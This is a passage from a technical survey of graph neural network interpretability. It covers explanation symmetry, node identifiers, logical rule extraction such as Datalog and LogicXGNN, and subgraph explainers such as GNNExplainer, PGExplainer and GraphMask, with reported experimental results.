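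Xu and colleagues compared two gradient methods on MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules. Saliency uses the derivative of the output, while Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a line from a baseline input to the actual one. Both methods gave the two atoms the same score in every pair related by an automorphism. Among 325 pairs that had the same colour but no such automorphism, the scores were equal in 57.9% under saliency and 20.0% under Integrated Gradients. So even when a network provably gives two nodes the same state, their attributions can differ.

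### Do explainers respect the symmetry?

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) gave an early formal treatment of this question in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. Their approach covers any finite group of symmetries, including shifts of an image and renumberings of a graph. They argue that a faithful explanation should respect any symmetry that leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

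What this requires depends on the explanation. Scores for nodes should move with the nodes, so they should be equivariant. A list of influential training examples, or of concepts present in the input, should stay the same, so it should be invariant. For an explanation $e$ that scores the nodes of a graph, their equivariance metric is

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}s\big(e(PX,PAP^\top),\;P\,e(X,A)\big)$$

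where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The invariance metric is the same except that it compares $e(PX,PAP^\top)$ with $e(X,A)$ itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved when several kinds of method are certain to score 1:

| Kind of explanation | Should be | Guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores from gradients or from replacing features | Equivariant | The baseline input is unchanged by the symmetry |
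| Influential training examples, found from the model's loss | Invariant | Always |
| Influential training examples, found from internal states | Invariant | The states come from an invariant layer |
| Concepts, found from internal states | Invariant | The states come from an invariant layer |

In a GNN, an all-zero baseline meets the first condition, and the layers after the readout are invariant.

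For the graph experiment, they trained a GNN with five message-passing layers on Mutagenicity and randomly renumbered the atoms of each of 433 test molecules 50 times. Of the methods they could apply, only Gradient SHAP scored clearly below 1. It uses random baselines, so its attributions can change even when the prediction does not. They did not test any explainer designed for graphs, and they could not use several of the general methods because molecules have different numbers of atoms.

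They also showed that any method can be made invariant by averaging its explanations over all the symmetries, or approximately invariant by averaging over a sample of them. But a perfect score is only a minimum requirement, because an explainer that rated every node equally would be perfectly equivariant without telling us which nodes matter.

### When a symmetric explanation has to choose

Even a perfectly equivariant explainer can lead to an arbitrary report, as Xu and colleagues showed with 25 MUTAG molecules that each have two interchangeable nitro groups. Saliency and Integrated Gradients gave the two groups identical scores. But researchers usually report only the highest-scoring edges, often ten, and the cutoff can split a tie. With Integrated Gradients, the ten-edge report contained just one of the two groups in 6 of the 25 molecules, and which one depended on the order in which the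 computer stored the edges. Swapping in the other group never changed the network's output by more than rounding error.

GNNExplainer, a popular method that uses optimisation to search for a set of important edges, broke ties even before the cutoff. In one molecule it gave the two nitro groups scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the network gave identical outputs on their subgraphs.

If either nitro group alone is enough for the prediction, there are two equally good smallest explanations, each containing one group. An explainer can choose one arbitrarily, report both groups together in a larger explanation, or list the two as alternatives. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting whole sets of interchangeable edges. On MUTAG, this removed the arbitrary choices and added an average of 0.43 edges to each report.

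A standard stability check would not reveal the problem. An explainer that always breaks ties by storage order gets a perfect consistency score, while one that breaks them at random scores about 0.80, although their explanations are equally good. However, these ties explain little of the instability that other researchers have found in GNNExplainer. When GNNExplainer returned different explanations on different runs, only 0.4% of the differing pairs were symmetric versions of each other.

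A network given more information will not necessarily use it. The GCN that Xu and colleagues tested does not use bond types, so it cannot separate the two oxygens in a nitro group, which chemists conventionally draw with one double and one single bond. (This is harmless, since the two bonds are equivalent in reality.) On MUTAG, a network that takes bond types as input separated 99.7% of the atom pairs that differ only in bond type, but the same design separated only 13.9% on Mutagenicity.

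### Node identifiers and positional encodings

The simplest way to let a network distinguish more than colour refinement does is to give every node a unique identifier as an extra feature. A node in a triangle can then receive its own identifier back after three steps around the triangle, which cannot happen in a six-node ring. Loukas's result that message-passing networks can carry out any computation relies on such identifiers, but *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) warns that networks are prone to overfitting them.

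The network is still formally equivariant if the identifiers move with the nodes, but because the identifiers are arbitrary, its prediction is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the original graph. Many designers draw new random identifiers each time the network runs. The average prediction over all draws is then invariant, but a single prediction and its explanation might not be.

Training does not reliably make a network invariant to random node identifiers. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tested three GNN designs with such identifiers on four datasets, three of molecules and one of scientific papers. None of the networks became invariant, and they became less invariant as training went on. In work on images, Crabbé and van der Schaar found networks whose predictions stayed almost invariant during training while their gradients lost equivariance,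 which suggests that explanations could be affected more than predictions.

In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) study whether a network could benefit from identifiers without depending on which node gets which. They call a network key-invariant if it classifies a node the same way for every assignment of distinct identifiers. Such a network's expressive power depends on whether its update functions are continuous, meaning that small changes in the input can't cause sudden jumps in the output.

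If a network with identifiers adds up its messages, uses continuous functions and always gives a positive score for "yes" and a negative score for "no", it can provably make only the distinctions that some ordinary GNN could make without identifiers.

The ring and the triangle show why. If the triangle's nodes have the identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and the ring's nodes are numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in order, each ring node has the same computation tree as the triangle node with its number, so the network gives them the same score. The ring's repeated identifiers can then be changed very slightly so that all six are distinct. Because the functions are continuous, a small enough change can't turn a positive score negative or the reverse. The network therefore classifies ring nodes and triangle nodes the same way for this assignment and, by key-invariance, for every other assignment.

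There are two ways around the theorem. One is to let a score of exactly 0 mean "no". For example, a network can subtract the smallest identifier among a node's neighbours from the largest. The result is positive if the node has at least two neighbours and 0 if it has one. A network that aggregates with a maximum could not distinguish these cases without identifiers. But the positive score can be tiny when the identifiers are close together. The other way is to allow discontinuous functions. Key-invariant networks with arbitrary functions and sum aggregation can compute any property that depends only on a node's surroundings out to a fixed distance.

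Most trained GNNs use continuous functions. If such a classifier makes distinctions that colour refinement cannot, and its scores are clearly positive or clearly negative, we should suspect that its answers depend on the identifiers. The proof assumes that identifiers can be almost equal, so it does not cover a network whose identifiers are always whole numbers.

Positional encodings can avoid arbitrary labels if a rule computes them from the graph without using the node order. The network then stays equivariant, and an auditor can include the encodings in the starting colours. But such a rule must give interchangeable nodes the same encoding, so it can't provide unique identifiers for a symmetric graph. *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum* (2025) describes a method based on eigenvectors, which are characteristic patterns of values across the graph's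 nodes. It proves that the method produces unique identifiers without losing equivariance if the graph has no interchangeable nodes and each eigenvector has at most one zero.

Checking whether a finished network is key-invariant can be harder than designing one that is. Soeteman and colleagues prove that, for one class of networks that aggregate with a maximum, no algorithm can always decide whether a given network is key-invariant. An auditor can still reassign the identifiers many times and compare the predictions. If a prediction changes, the network depends on the identifiers, but this test can't prove key-invariance, however many times the predictions stay the same.

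## Logical rules: stating what a network computes

The limits in the last two sections rule out some accounts of what a network does, but they don't supply the right one. One way to state what a network does is to write a logical rule that gives the same answers. Take the rule "this node is red and has at least two blue neighbours". In graded modal logic, a language for describing nodes by their surroundings, it reads

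$$\text{Red}\wedge\Diamond^{\ge 2}\,\text{Blue}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi$ means "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$". Every formula in the logic consists of node colours, "and", "not", and this counting operator with some fixed $k$. The operators can also be nested. For example, $\Diamond^{\ge 2}(\text{Blue}\wedge\Diamond^{\ge 1}\,\text{Red})$ holds at a node with at least two blue neighbours that each have a red neighbour.

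### From formulas to layers

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues gave a recipe for turning any such formula into a message-passing network, in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Each part of the formula gets its own entry in the node's state, which should end up as 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 if it is false. The first example needs four entries, for "red", "blue", "at least two blue neighbours" and the whole formula. Write $\text{clip}(z)$ for $z$ cut off below at 0 and above at 1. The network computes

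$$\text{two blue}=\text{clip}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}\text{blue}_u-1\Big),\qquad \text{whole}=\text{clip}(\text{red}+\text{two blue}-1)$$

On the path A–B–C–D–E, let A and C be blue, B and D red, and E green. B has two blue neighbours, so its third entry becomes 1 in the first layer and its fourth becomes 1 in the second. D has only one blue neighbour, so its third and fourth entries stay at 0.

Each level of nesting reaches one hop further, so whether a formula of depth $d$ is true at a node depends only on that node's computation tree of depth $d$. A network therefore needs up to $d$ layers to gather the information, and $d$ layers are enough if each update function can also compute "and" and "not". The simple network above instead used a second layer for the "and".

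### Which properties a network can express

Barceló and colleagues also proved a converse for properties expressible in first-order logic, which builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "there is a node" and "for every node". Some message-passing network can classify nodes by such a property, correctly on every graph, if and only if graded modal logic can express the property. The result allows any aggregation and update functions but excludes networks in which a readout feeds back into the layers.

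"This node is red and the graph contains a green node" is a first-order property that the logic cannot express. An $L$-layer network without a readout cannot compute it, because the only green node may be more than $L$ hops away. With a readout, one layer is enough. In an experiment with a similar property on chains, seven-layer networks without readouts reached only 89% accuracy, while a one-layer network with a readout reached 100%.

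With a readout in each layer, networks can express everything in C2, a version of first-order logic that has only two variables but allows counting. An example is "this node is red, and some node not joined to it has at least two blue neighbours". To check the second condition, the network counts the nodes with at least two blue neighbours, first in the whole graph and then among the node's own neighbours. If the first count is larger, at least one such node is not joined to it.

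Barceló and colleagues left open whether C2 covers every first-order property that such networks can compute. It does not, as Hauke and Wałęga proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C^2* (2026). Their counterexample is a strict linear order, a directed graph whose nodes can stand in a line so that every node has an edge to all later ones. C2 can't express this property, but a three-layer network can check it:

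1. Each node with $n$ incoming edges sets its state to $10^n$.
2. Each node adds up the states of the nodes that point to it.
3. The readout checks that all the states from step 1 differ, and that each node with $n$ incoming edges has a sum made of $n$ ones.

For four nodes in order, the states are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the sums are 0, 1, 11 and 111. Hauke and Wałęga extended the proof to undirected graphs by representing directed edges as coloured paths.

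Even without a readout, many networks compute properties that are not first-order. For example, a network can add 1 for each blue neighbour, subtract 1 for each red one, and output yes if the total is at least 0. Nunn and Schwarzentruber point out in *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that no first-order formula can compare two counts like this. Graded modal logic can express "at least five blue and at most five red", but the general comparison would need a separate clause for every number. Nunn and Schwarzentruber extend the logic with linear inequalities between counts and translate a class of networks into it exactly. Their translation replaces each entry of each state with an inequality whose coefficients are the network's weights, so the result may be no easier to read than the weights.

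### Three claims about a rule

Suppose a graph neural network recommends people in a social network, and someone proposes the rule "anyone with a musician friend gets recommended". This could mean that some graph neural network can behave this way, which the theorem of Barceló and colleagues settles without examining any trained network. It could mean that this trained network recommends everyone with a musician friend on every possible graph, in which case logicians call the rule sound for the network. Or it could mean only that the rule and the network usually agree on a particular dataset, and they may disagree on other graphs.

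Training may fail to find a rule that a network's architecture can express. When Barceló and colleagues trained networks with readouts on a more deeply nested C2 property, the best accuracy on new graphs was about 80%, although some network of this kind computes the property perfectly.

The network may also recommend people who don't satisfy a sound rule. If it recommends only people who satisfy the rule, the rule is complete. A rule set that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network.

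### Monotonic networks and Datalog

Researchers have mostly looked for sound rules in networks that complete knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Ann advises Bob". They write the rules in Datalog, a language in which a list of conditions, called the body, implies a conclusion, called the head. An example is

$$\text{Advises}(x,y)\wedge\text{Student}(y)\rightarrow\text{Professor}(x)$$

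Basic Datalog has no "not", so adding facts can never cancel a conclusion. A network behaves the same way if its weights are never negative, its activation functions never decrease, and it aggregates with a sum or a maximum. In such a network, called monotonic, adding an edge or a label to the graph can only raise the scores or leave them unchanged.

This makes soundness easy to test. To check the rule above, build a tiny graph that contains only the two facts in its body, and run the network on it. If the network predicts that $x$ is a professor, it will make the same prediction in every larger graph that contains those facts, because the extra facts can't lower the score. If it doesn't, the tiny graph is itself a counterexample. (Since $x$ and $y$ could be the same person, the test must also cover that case.)

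A monotonic network also has an equivalent finite set of rules. In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that such a network has only finitely many smallest computation trees on which its output is positive, and each can serve as the body of one rule. These rules use graded modal logic without "not". Wałęga and Cuenca Grau also show that every monotonic network has an equivalent with no negative weights, so forbidding negative weights excludes only non-monotonic functions.

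Those functions include every rule with an exception. "Birds fly unless they are penguins" isn't monotonic, because learning that a bird is a penguin should cancel the prediction that it flies.

### Accurate networks without sound rules

Most GNNs have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues tested how these weights affect soundness. A relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) has a separate weight matrix for each type of edge. The researchers trained two-layer R-GCNs with sum aggregation on standard benchmarks and on datasets to which they had added the consequences of known rules, some as simple as $R(x,y)\rightarrow S(x,y)$.

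The networks trained in the usual way had no sound Datalog rules on any dataset, even where they were 99.66% accurate. The proof constructs a counterexample to every rule. It starts with the small graph that satisfies the rule's body, attaches one new node to $x$, and gives that node $d$ further neighbours. If the weights along this route have a negative overall effect, the score at $x$ eventually falls as $d$ grows, until the network no longer makes the prediction. Morris and colleagues found such a route for every output of every normally trained network.

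Soundness is a strict standard, because the counterexample may need far more neighbours than any node has in practice, and a rule that fails only in such cases could still be useful to an auditor. Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. Their result still shows that high test accuracy is not evidence that a network follows a rule on every input, even when the rule generated the data.

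They then retrained the networks, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The table gives the test accuracy of both versions and the percentage of the added monotonic rules that were sound for the retrained networks. The last two datasets also contain rules with exceptions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, no negative weights | Added rules that were sound |
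|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FB-hier | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB-sym | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

Forbidding negative weights barely reduced accuracy where the true rules were monotonic, and often improved it. Where the rules had exceptions, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. The WN-hier_nmhier dataset is deliberately hard, since its incorrect examples include facts that a network would predict if it ignored the exceptions. On three standard benchmarks, the restricted networks were more accurate than the normal ones, but this comparison is less reliable because the validation data were of little use for choosing the threshold for a "yes".

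A compromise is to set only the smallest weights to zero, until a chosen share of the outputs is monotonic. On WN-hier_nmhier, accuracy fell to 79.5% when about 9% of the outputs were monotonic and to 69.6% when about 55% were. At the 9% setting, none of the added rules was sound yet.

### Averaging, and rules with empty bodies

Many GNNs average over neighbours, and an average can fall when a node gains a neighbour, even if no weight is negative. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) prove that only very simple monotonic rules can be sound for such networks. A rule's body can list the node's own labels and the types of edges it has, but describing the node's neighbours adds nothing.

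To see why, suppose the rule "anyone who advises a student is a professor" is sound. If a person advises one student and we keep adding advisees about whom nothing is known, the rule still applies, so the network must keep predicting "professor". But the student's share of the average shrinks towards zero, so the person's score approaches the score of someone who has only unknown advisees. That second score must also reach the threshold, so the simpler rule "anyone who advises someone is a professor" is sound too.

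Morris and Horrocks trained two-layer averaging networks on seven datasets, with and without negative weights, using five random seeds each. Training without negative weights raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5% on WN18RRv1 and from 75.2% to 93.4% on NELLv1, two standard benchmarks. It lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5% on LUBM, a dataset about universities, and from 86.2% to 71.6% on WN-hier_nmhier.

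They then searched the restricted networks for sound rules of the simple form. On LUBM they found an average of 11.6 per network, of which 2 had empty bodies. A rule with an empty body has no conditions, so the network predicts its conclusion for everything. One such rule was "everything is a publication". Publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, so the network received no messages from neighbours that could help it recognise them. On another benchmark, FB237v1, an average of 29 rules had empty bodies. Other rules were more plausible but still wrong, such as "anyone who advises someone is an associate professor".

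Here the rules revealed a fault that the accuracy scores did not show, but the method can also miss what a network has learned. On WN-sym, where the added rules have the form $R(x,y)\rightarrow R(y,x)$, the averaging networks were 100% accurate but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules. The sum networks of Morris and colleagues satisfied all the added rules on the same dataset.

### LogicXGNN: rules that imitate a network

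Another approach accepts any trained network and looks for rules that agree with it on a dataset, without a guarantee for other graphs. Geng, Zhao and colleagues describe one such method in *LOGICXGNN* (2025). For a network that classifies whole graphs by averaging the final node states, it works as follows:

1. Record the shape of the region within $L$ hops of every node in the training graphs, where $L$ is the number of layers. Colour refinement, run without features, gives each shape a code.
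2. Fit a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, that predicts the network's output from the averaged state. Keep the entries and thresholds that the tree uses.
3. Apply the same thresholds to each node's own state, which gives a string of 0s and 1s. A shape code and a string together form a predicate. A graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes matches both.
4. List which training graphs satisfy which predicates, and fit a second decision tree that predicts the network's output from this list. Its branches are the rules.
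5. Translate the predicates back into input features. Where two predicates have the same shape but different strings, fit another tree that separates them, for example by the type of the central atom.

In a toy example with five graphs and a one-layer network, steps 1 to 3 produce six predicates. The second tree uses only one of them, and the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

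Steps 2 and 3 lose information. A threshold that works for an average may not be meaningful for a single node. A predicate also records only whether a matching node exists, while the network's average depends on the proportion of nodes that match.

In *GRAPHTRAIL*, an earlier paper, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues use computation trees instead of shapes. They note that a graph with $n$ nodes can have up to $2^n$ subgraphs but has only $n$ computation trees, and that these trees determine the network's output. Their method ranks the trees by Shapley value, keeps the top few, and searches for a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of" that matches the network's predictions, penalising longer formulas.

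GraphTrail shows its result to a user by drawing each tree as a piece of a graph, and Geng and colleagues found problems with these drawings. On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules enter the brain, none of the pieces was a valid chemical fragment, while on Mutagenicity 62% were. They attribute the invalid fragments partly to a bug that attaches features to the wrong nodes. A more basic problem is that different graphs, such as the triangle and the six-node ring, can produce the same computation tree, so the tree alone doesn't determine which piece to draw.

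Geng and colleagues therefore scored both methods on the rules in the form users would receive. The score is the percentage of test graphs on which the rules' prediction matches the network's, weighted so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial graphs) | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| BBBP | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 65.9% |
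| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 73.8% | 60.0% |
| IMDB (film casts) | 74.2% | 35.4% |

The comparison somewhat favours LogicXGNN because its predicates could match through the feature rules from step 5, while GraphTrail's had to match the drawn piece exactly. A formula over computation trees might also describe the network well even if its drawings are wrong, though a chemist would rely on the drawings.

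LogicXGNN's rules leave much of the network's behavior unexplained, by the method's own scores. On Mutagenicity, the rules disagree with the network on nearly one graph in five, after weighting. On a large dataset of Twitch users, they scored 59.7%, not far above the 50% that always giving the same answer would score if the two classes count equally. Running the network is an easier and more accurate way to get its prediction for a new molecule than applying the rules. The rules are more useful as a source of hypotheses about what the network has learned.

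### How long the rules get

Even an exact set of rules may be too long to read. On FB237v1, the sum networks without negative weights had an average of 13,640 sound rules with only one condition. Morris and colleagues could not check rules with two conditions on that dataset because there were too many candidates.

Capping the counts does not solve this. In *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2026), Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga prove that networks whose aggregation ignores repeats of the same neighbour state beyond some fixed number match graded modal logic exactly. Each such network has finitely many possible node states, so in principle a finite formula describes it. But with two yes-or-no features and a cap of two, the paper's upper bound on the number of states is 324 after one layer and about $10^{157}$ after two. A trained network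 may use far fewer, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

Rules for single predictions are shorter. For any prediction of an averaging network without negative weights, Morris and Horrocks can write a sound rule by describing the node's whole neighbourhood out to $L$ hops, including how many neighbours each node has. On LUBM these rules averaged 25 conditions, and they barely generalise because they apply only to nodes with nearly the same surroundings. Using a simple sound rule whenever one was available reduced the average to 11. Simple rules, which the search limited to four conditions, covered all but 22 of about 1,990 correct positive predictions, so a few very long rules account for the high average. Some of the simple rules were the absurd ones, so "everything is a publication" counts as a sound explanation of why the network labelled a particular paper as a publication.

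With LogicXGNN, the user controls the length of the rules by limiting the depth of the second decision tree. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. At depth 5, the extracted rules contained clauses for two of the three possible pairs, and the full rule appeared only at depth 10. A person can state the full rule in one sentence because "house" is a single word, but LogicXGNN has to build the concept of a house from the neighbourhoods of individual nodes.

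## Subgraph explanations: finding the edges and features behind a prediction

The rules in the last section describe how a network behaves across many graphs. Often we only want to know why it made one prediction, such as labelling a particular molecule mutagenic. A subgraph explanation is a small set of the input graph's edges and node features that accounts for that prediction.

An explanation can account for a prediction in two senses. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same however the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if changing the explanation's own edges or features changes the prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other, and explainers differ in which one they are designed to find.

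The search is large because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ sets of edges. A typical molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 31 bonds, which gives roughly two billion sets. Locality narrows the search for node predictions, because an explainer can ignore edges whose messages cannot reach the node within the model's layers. On the five-node path A–B–C–D–E, only the edges A–B and B–C can affect A's state after two layers, which leaves 4 sets to consider instead of 16. The GCN is again an exception because of how it scales messages. Locality does not rule out any edges when the prediction is about the whole graph.

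### How GNNExplainer works

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the first general explainer for GNNs. It looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y,(G_S,X_S))=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the network's prediction of the class. The first term is fixed because the network is already trained, so maximising mutual information means finding the subgraph, within a size limit, that leaves the prediction least uncertain.

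The network could satisfy this objective by assigning a very high probability to the wrong class. In practice, GNNExplainer therefore maximises the probability of the class $\hat y$ that the network originally predicted.

Testing every subgraph would take too long, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the edge's messages by it. These weights form a soft mask, which gradient descent can adjust. With the two penalties that most implementations include, the mask minimises

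$$-\log P(\hat y\mid A_c\odot\omega,\,X_c)+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e+\beta H(\omega)$$

where $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the receptive field, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The $\alpha$ term penalises large explanations. The $\beta$ term is the average of $-\omega_e\log\omega_e-(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)$, which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards a clear yes or no. After 100 to 300 steps, GNNExplainer discards the edges with low weights.

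On the five-node path, A's output under a soft mask is $1+\omega_{AB}^2+2\omega_{AB}\omega_{BC}$, which is 4 when both weights are 1 and 1.75 when both are 0.5. The training data contains no half-present edges, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it behaves on real graphs. Ying and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities of keeping each edge, and replace the average loss over random subgraphs with the loss on one averaged graph. Their argument for this approximation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that it often gave good explanations anyway.

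GNNExplainer also learns a feature mask shared by all nodes in the explanation. It replaces masked features with random values drawn from the data. If it set them to zero instead, a feature that is already zero, like B's, would always look irrelevant.

### Planted motifs and mutagenic molecules

To test an explainer, researchers need to know the right explanation. Ying and colleagues built four artificial datasets by attaching small patterns, called motifs, to a larger graph:

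| Dataset | Base graph | 80 copies of |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 300-node random graph | Five-node house |
| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs, with node features | Five-node house (in each graph) |
| Tree-Cycles | Eight-level binary tree | Six-node ring |
| Tree-Grid | Eight-level binary tree | 3-by-3 grid |

In BA-Shapes, for example, the network classifies each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all the houses. The networks were at least 95% accurate. Ying and colleagues scored each explainer by how well its weights separated the motif's edges from the others. GNNExplainer outperformed gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid.

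This test favours GNNExplainer in one respect, because the researchers set the explanation to the size of the true motif, which a user would not know. The test also counts the whole motif as the correct explanation, but a network could recognise the top of a house from only some of its edges. An explanation that correctly identified those edges would then score badly.

On Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists associate with mutations. On 2,000 Reddit threads, its explanations for question-and-answer threads contained two or three users connected to many others, probably experts answering questions. Explanations for general discussions looked more like trees. Ying and colleagues also aligned the explanations for ten examples from one class and took their median as a prototype. The prototype for mutagenic molecules contained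 the NO₂ group.

### Edge gradients

A simpler way to score an edge is to differentiate the output with respect to the edge's weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) showed that GNNExplainer often does little more than check the sign of this derivative.

Suppose a network outputs a score $z$ and predicts "yes" with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is increasing. Ignoring the penalties, the best weight for an edge is 1 if $z$ increases with that weight everywhere between 0 and 1, and 0 if $z$ decreases everywhere. The size of the derivative affects how fast gradient descent reaches the best weight, but not what that weight is. For a network with one linear layer, the derivative never changes sign, so the best mask keeps exactly the edges that support the prediction.

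As a result, GNNExplainer gives the same score, 0, to irrelevant edges and to edges that count against the prediction. He and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's mask with one that keeps every edge whose gradient is above a small threshold, and the average cosine similarity was 0.998. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target recovered the evidence against the prediction.

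The match was weaker, with a similarity of 0.85, in a four-layer network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node. That figure is hard to judge by itself, because masks without negative values tend to score as similar. For example, a large mask of random values between 0 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.87 to a mask that keeps everything.

He and colleagues also checked how often a gradient changes sign as an edge's weight goes from 1 to 0. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign in networks that classify nodes, but almost all did in networks that classify whole graphs. The theorem's condition therefore fails for graph classification, even though GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the heuristic's there. The theorem also considers one edge at a time, while GNNExplainer adjusts all the weights together.

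Edge gradients have a second connection, to the method of removing an edge and measuring the change in output. The two can disagree even in a network that only adds. For A's output on the five-node path, they give:

| Edge | Gradient | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 3 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 |

The gradient for A–B is too large because some information crosses that edge twice, from A to B in the first layer and back in the second. If each layer has its own weight for the edge, the gradient for each message equals the drop in output when that message is removed. Both are 1 for the message from A to B in the first layer and 3 for the message from B to A in the second.

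He and colleagues prove that this holds in every linear GNN, and that removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. Neither result is guaranteed in nonlinear networks, but the two methods gave similar scores in those the team tested. Using gradients needs less computation, since one calculation produces all of them, while removal requires running the network once per edge.

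### One masker for many predictions

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train a second neural network, called PGExplainer, to produce masks for many inputs. For graph classification, it computes each edge's score from the final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ of its endpoints:

$$\omega_{ij}=\text{MLP}([z_i;\,z_j])$$

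where MLP is a small neural network. To explain a prediction about a node, it also receives that node's final state, because an edge can matter for one node and not for another. PGExplainer learns from essentially the same objective as GNNExplainer, summed over many predictions. It can then explain a new prediction without further training, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. On the planted-motif and mutagenicity tests, it ranked the expected edges better by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification.

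Part of that advantage depends on what counts as the right answer. In one molecule, GNNExplainer selected carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer selected both NO₂ groups. Luo, Cheng and colleagues count the rings as a mistake because rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, whereas Ying and colleagues had counted them as a success. Both teams judged the explanations by chemistry, which shows whether an explanation is plausible but not whether the network used those atoms. A shared masker also learns what explanations usually look like, so it may apply the same pattern to an unusual prediction.

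Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask, which also trains one masker but makes a separate decision about each edge in each layer. It replaces a masked message $m$ with a learned constant $b$:

$$\tilde m=z\,m+(1-z)\,b$$

where $z$ is 1 if GraphMask keeps the message and 0 if not. Deleting messages outright could disrupt a network that is used to a certain number of neighbours. GraphMask masks as many messages as it can while keeping the output within a set tolerance. "Superfluous" therefore means that a constant can stand in for the message, and deleting the edge entirely might still change the prediction.

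The masker decides whether to drop a message using only the message and the two nodes' current states, without access to later layers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this design to avoid what they call hindsight bias, where an explainer with access to the final answer finds a tiny subgraph that produces it, even though the network used much more of the graph. They demonstrated the problem with a network that determines whether a node with 6 to 12 coloured edges has more of one given colour than another. The network has to count every edge of both colours, but if the answer is yes, a single edge of the first colour is enough to reproduce it.

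| Method | Selected edges that were relevant | Relevant edges that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive removal search | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, one shared masker | 98.8% | 100% |

The exhaustive search did no better than GNNExplainer, so the problem is the objective rather than a failure to optimise it. GraphMask did better because it shared the masker across examples; when fitted to each example separately, it missed most of the relevant edges.

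Separate masks for each layer can also show which layers of a network use an edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of people and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges and reduced accuracy by 0.4%. About half of the kept edges were in the first layer. Edges between mentions with no other connection were often useful in that layer, but never in later ones. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its total score to the first layer. Yet removing that layer's messages reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer.

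### Attention weights as explanations

Attentional GNNs already compute a weight for each edge, which seems to offer an explanation for free. Ying and colleagues object that these weights are the same whichever node's prediction we want to explain. An edge between two strangers has one attention weight, even if it matters for one person's prediction and not for another's. There is also a different weight in each layer, with no obvious way to combine them. (Ying and colleagues averaged them when they used attention for comparison.)

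A more basic problem is that the attention weight describes only how strongly a node receives a message, not what the message contains. A message of all zeros contributes nothing, however high its weight.

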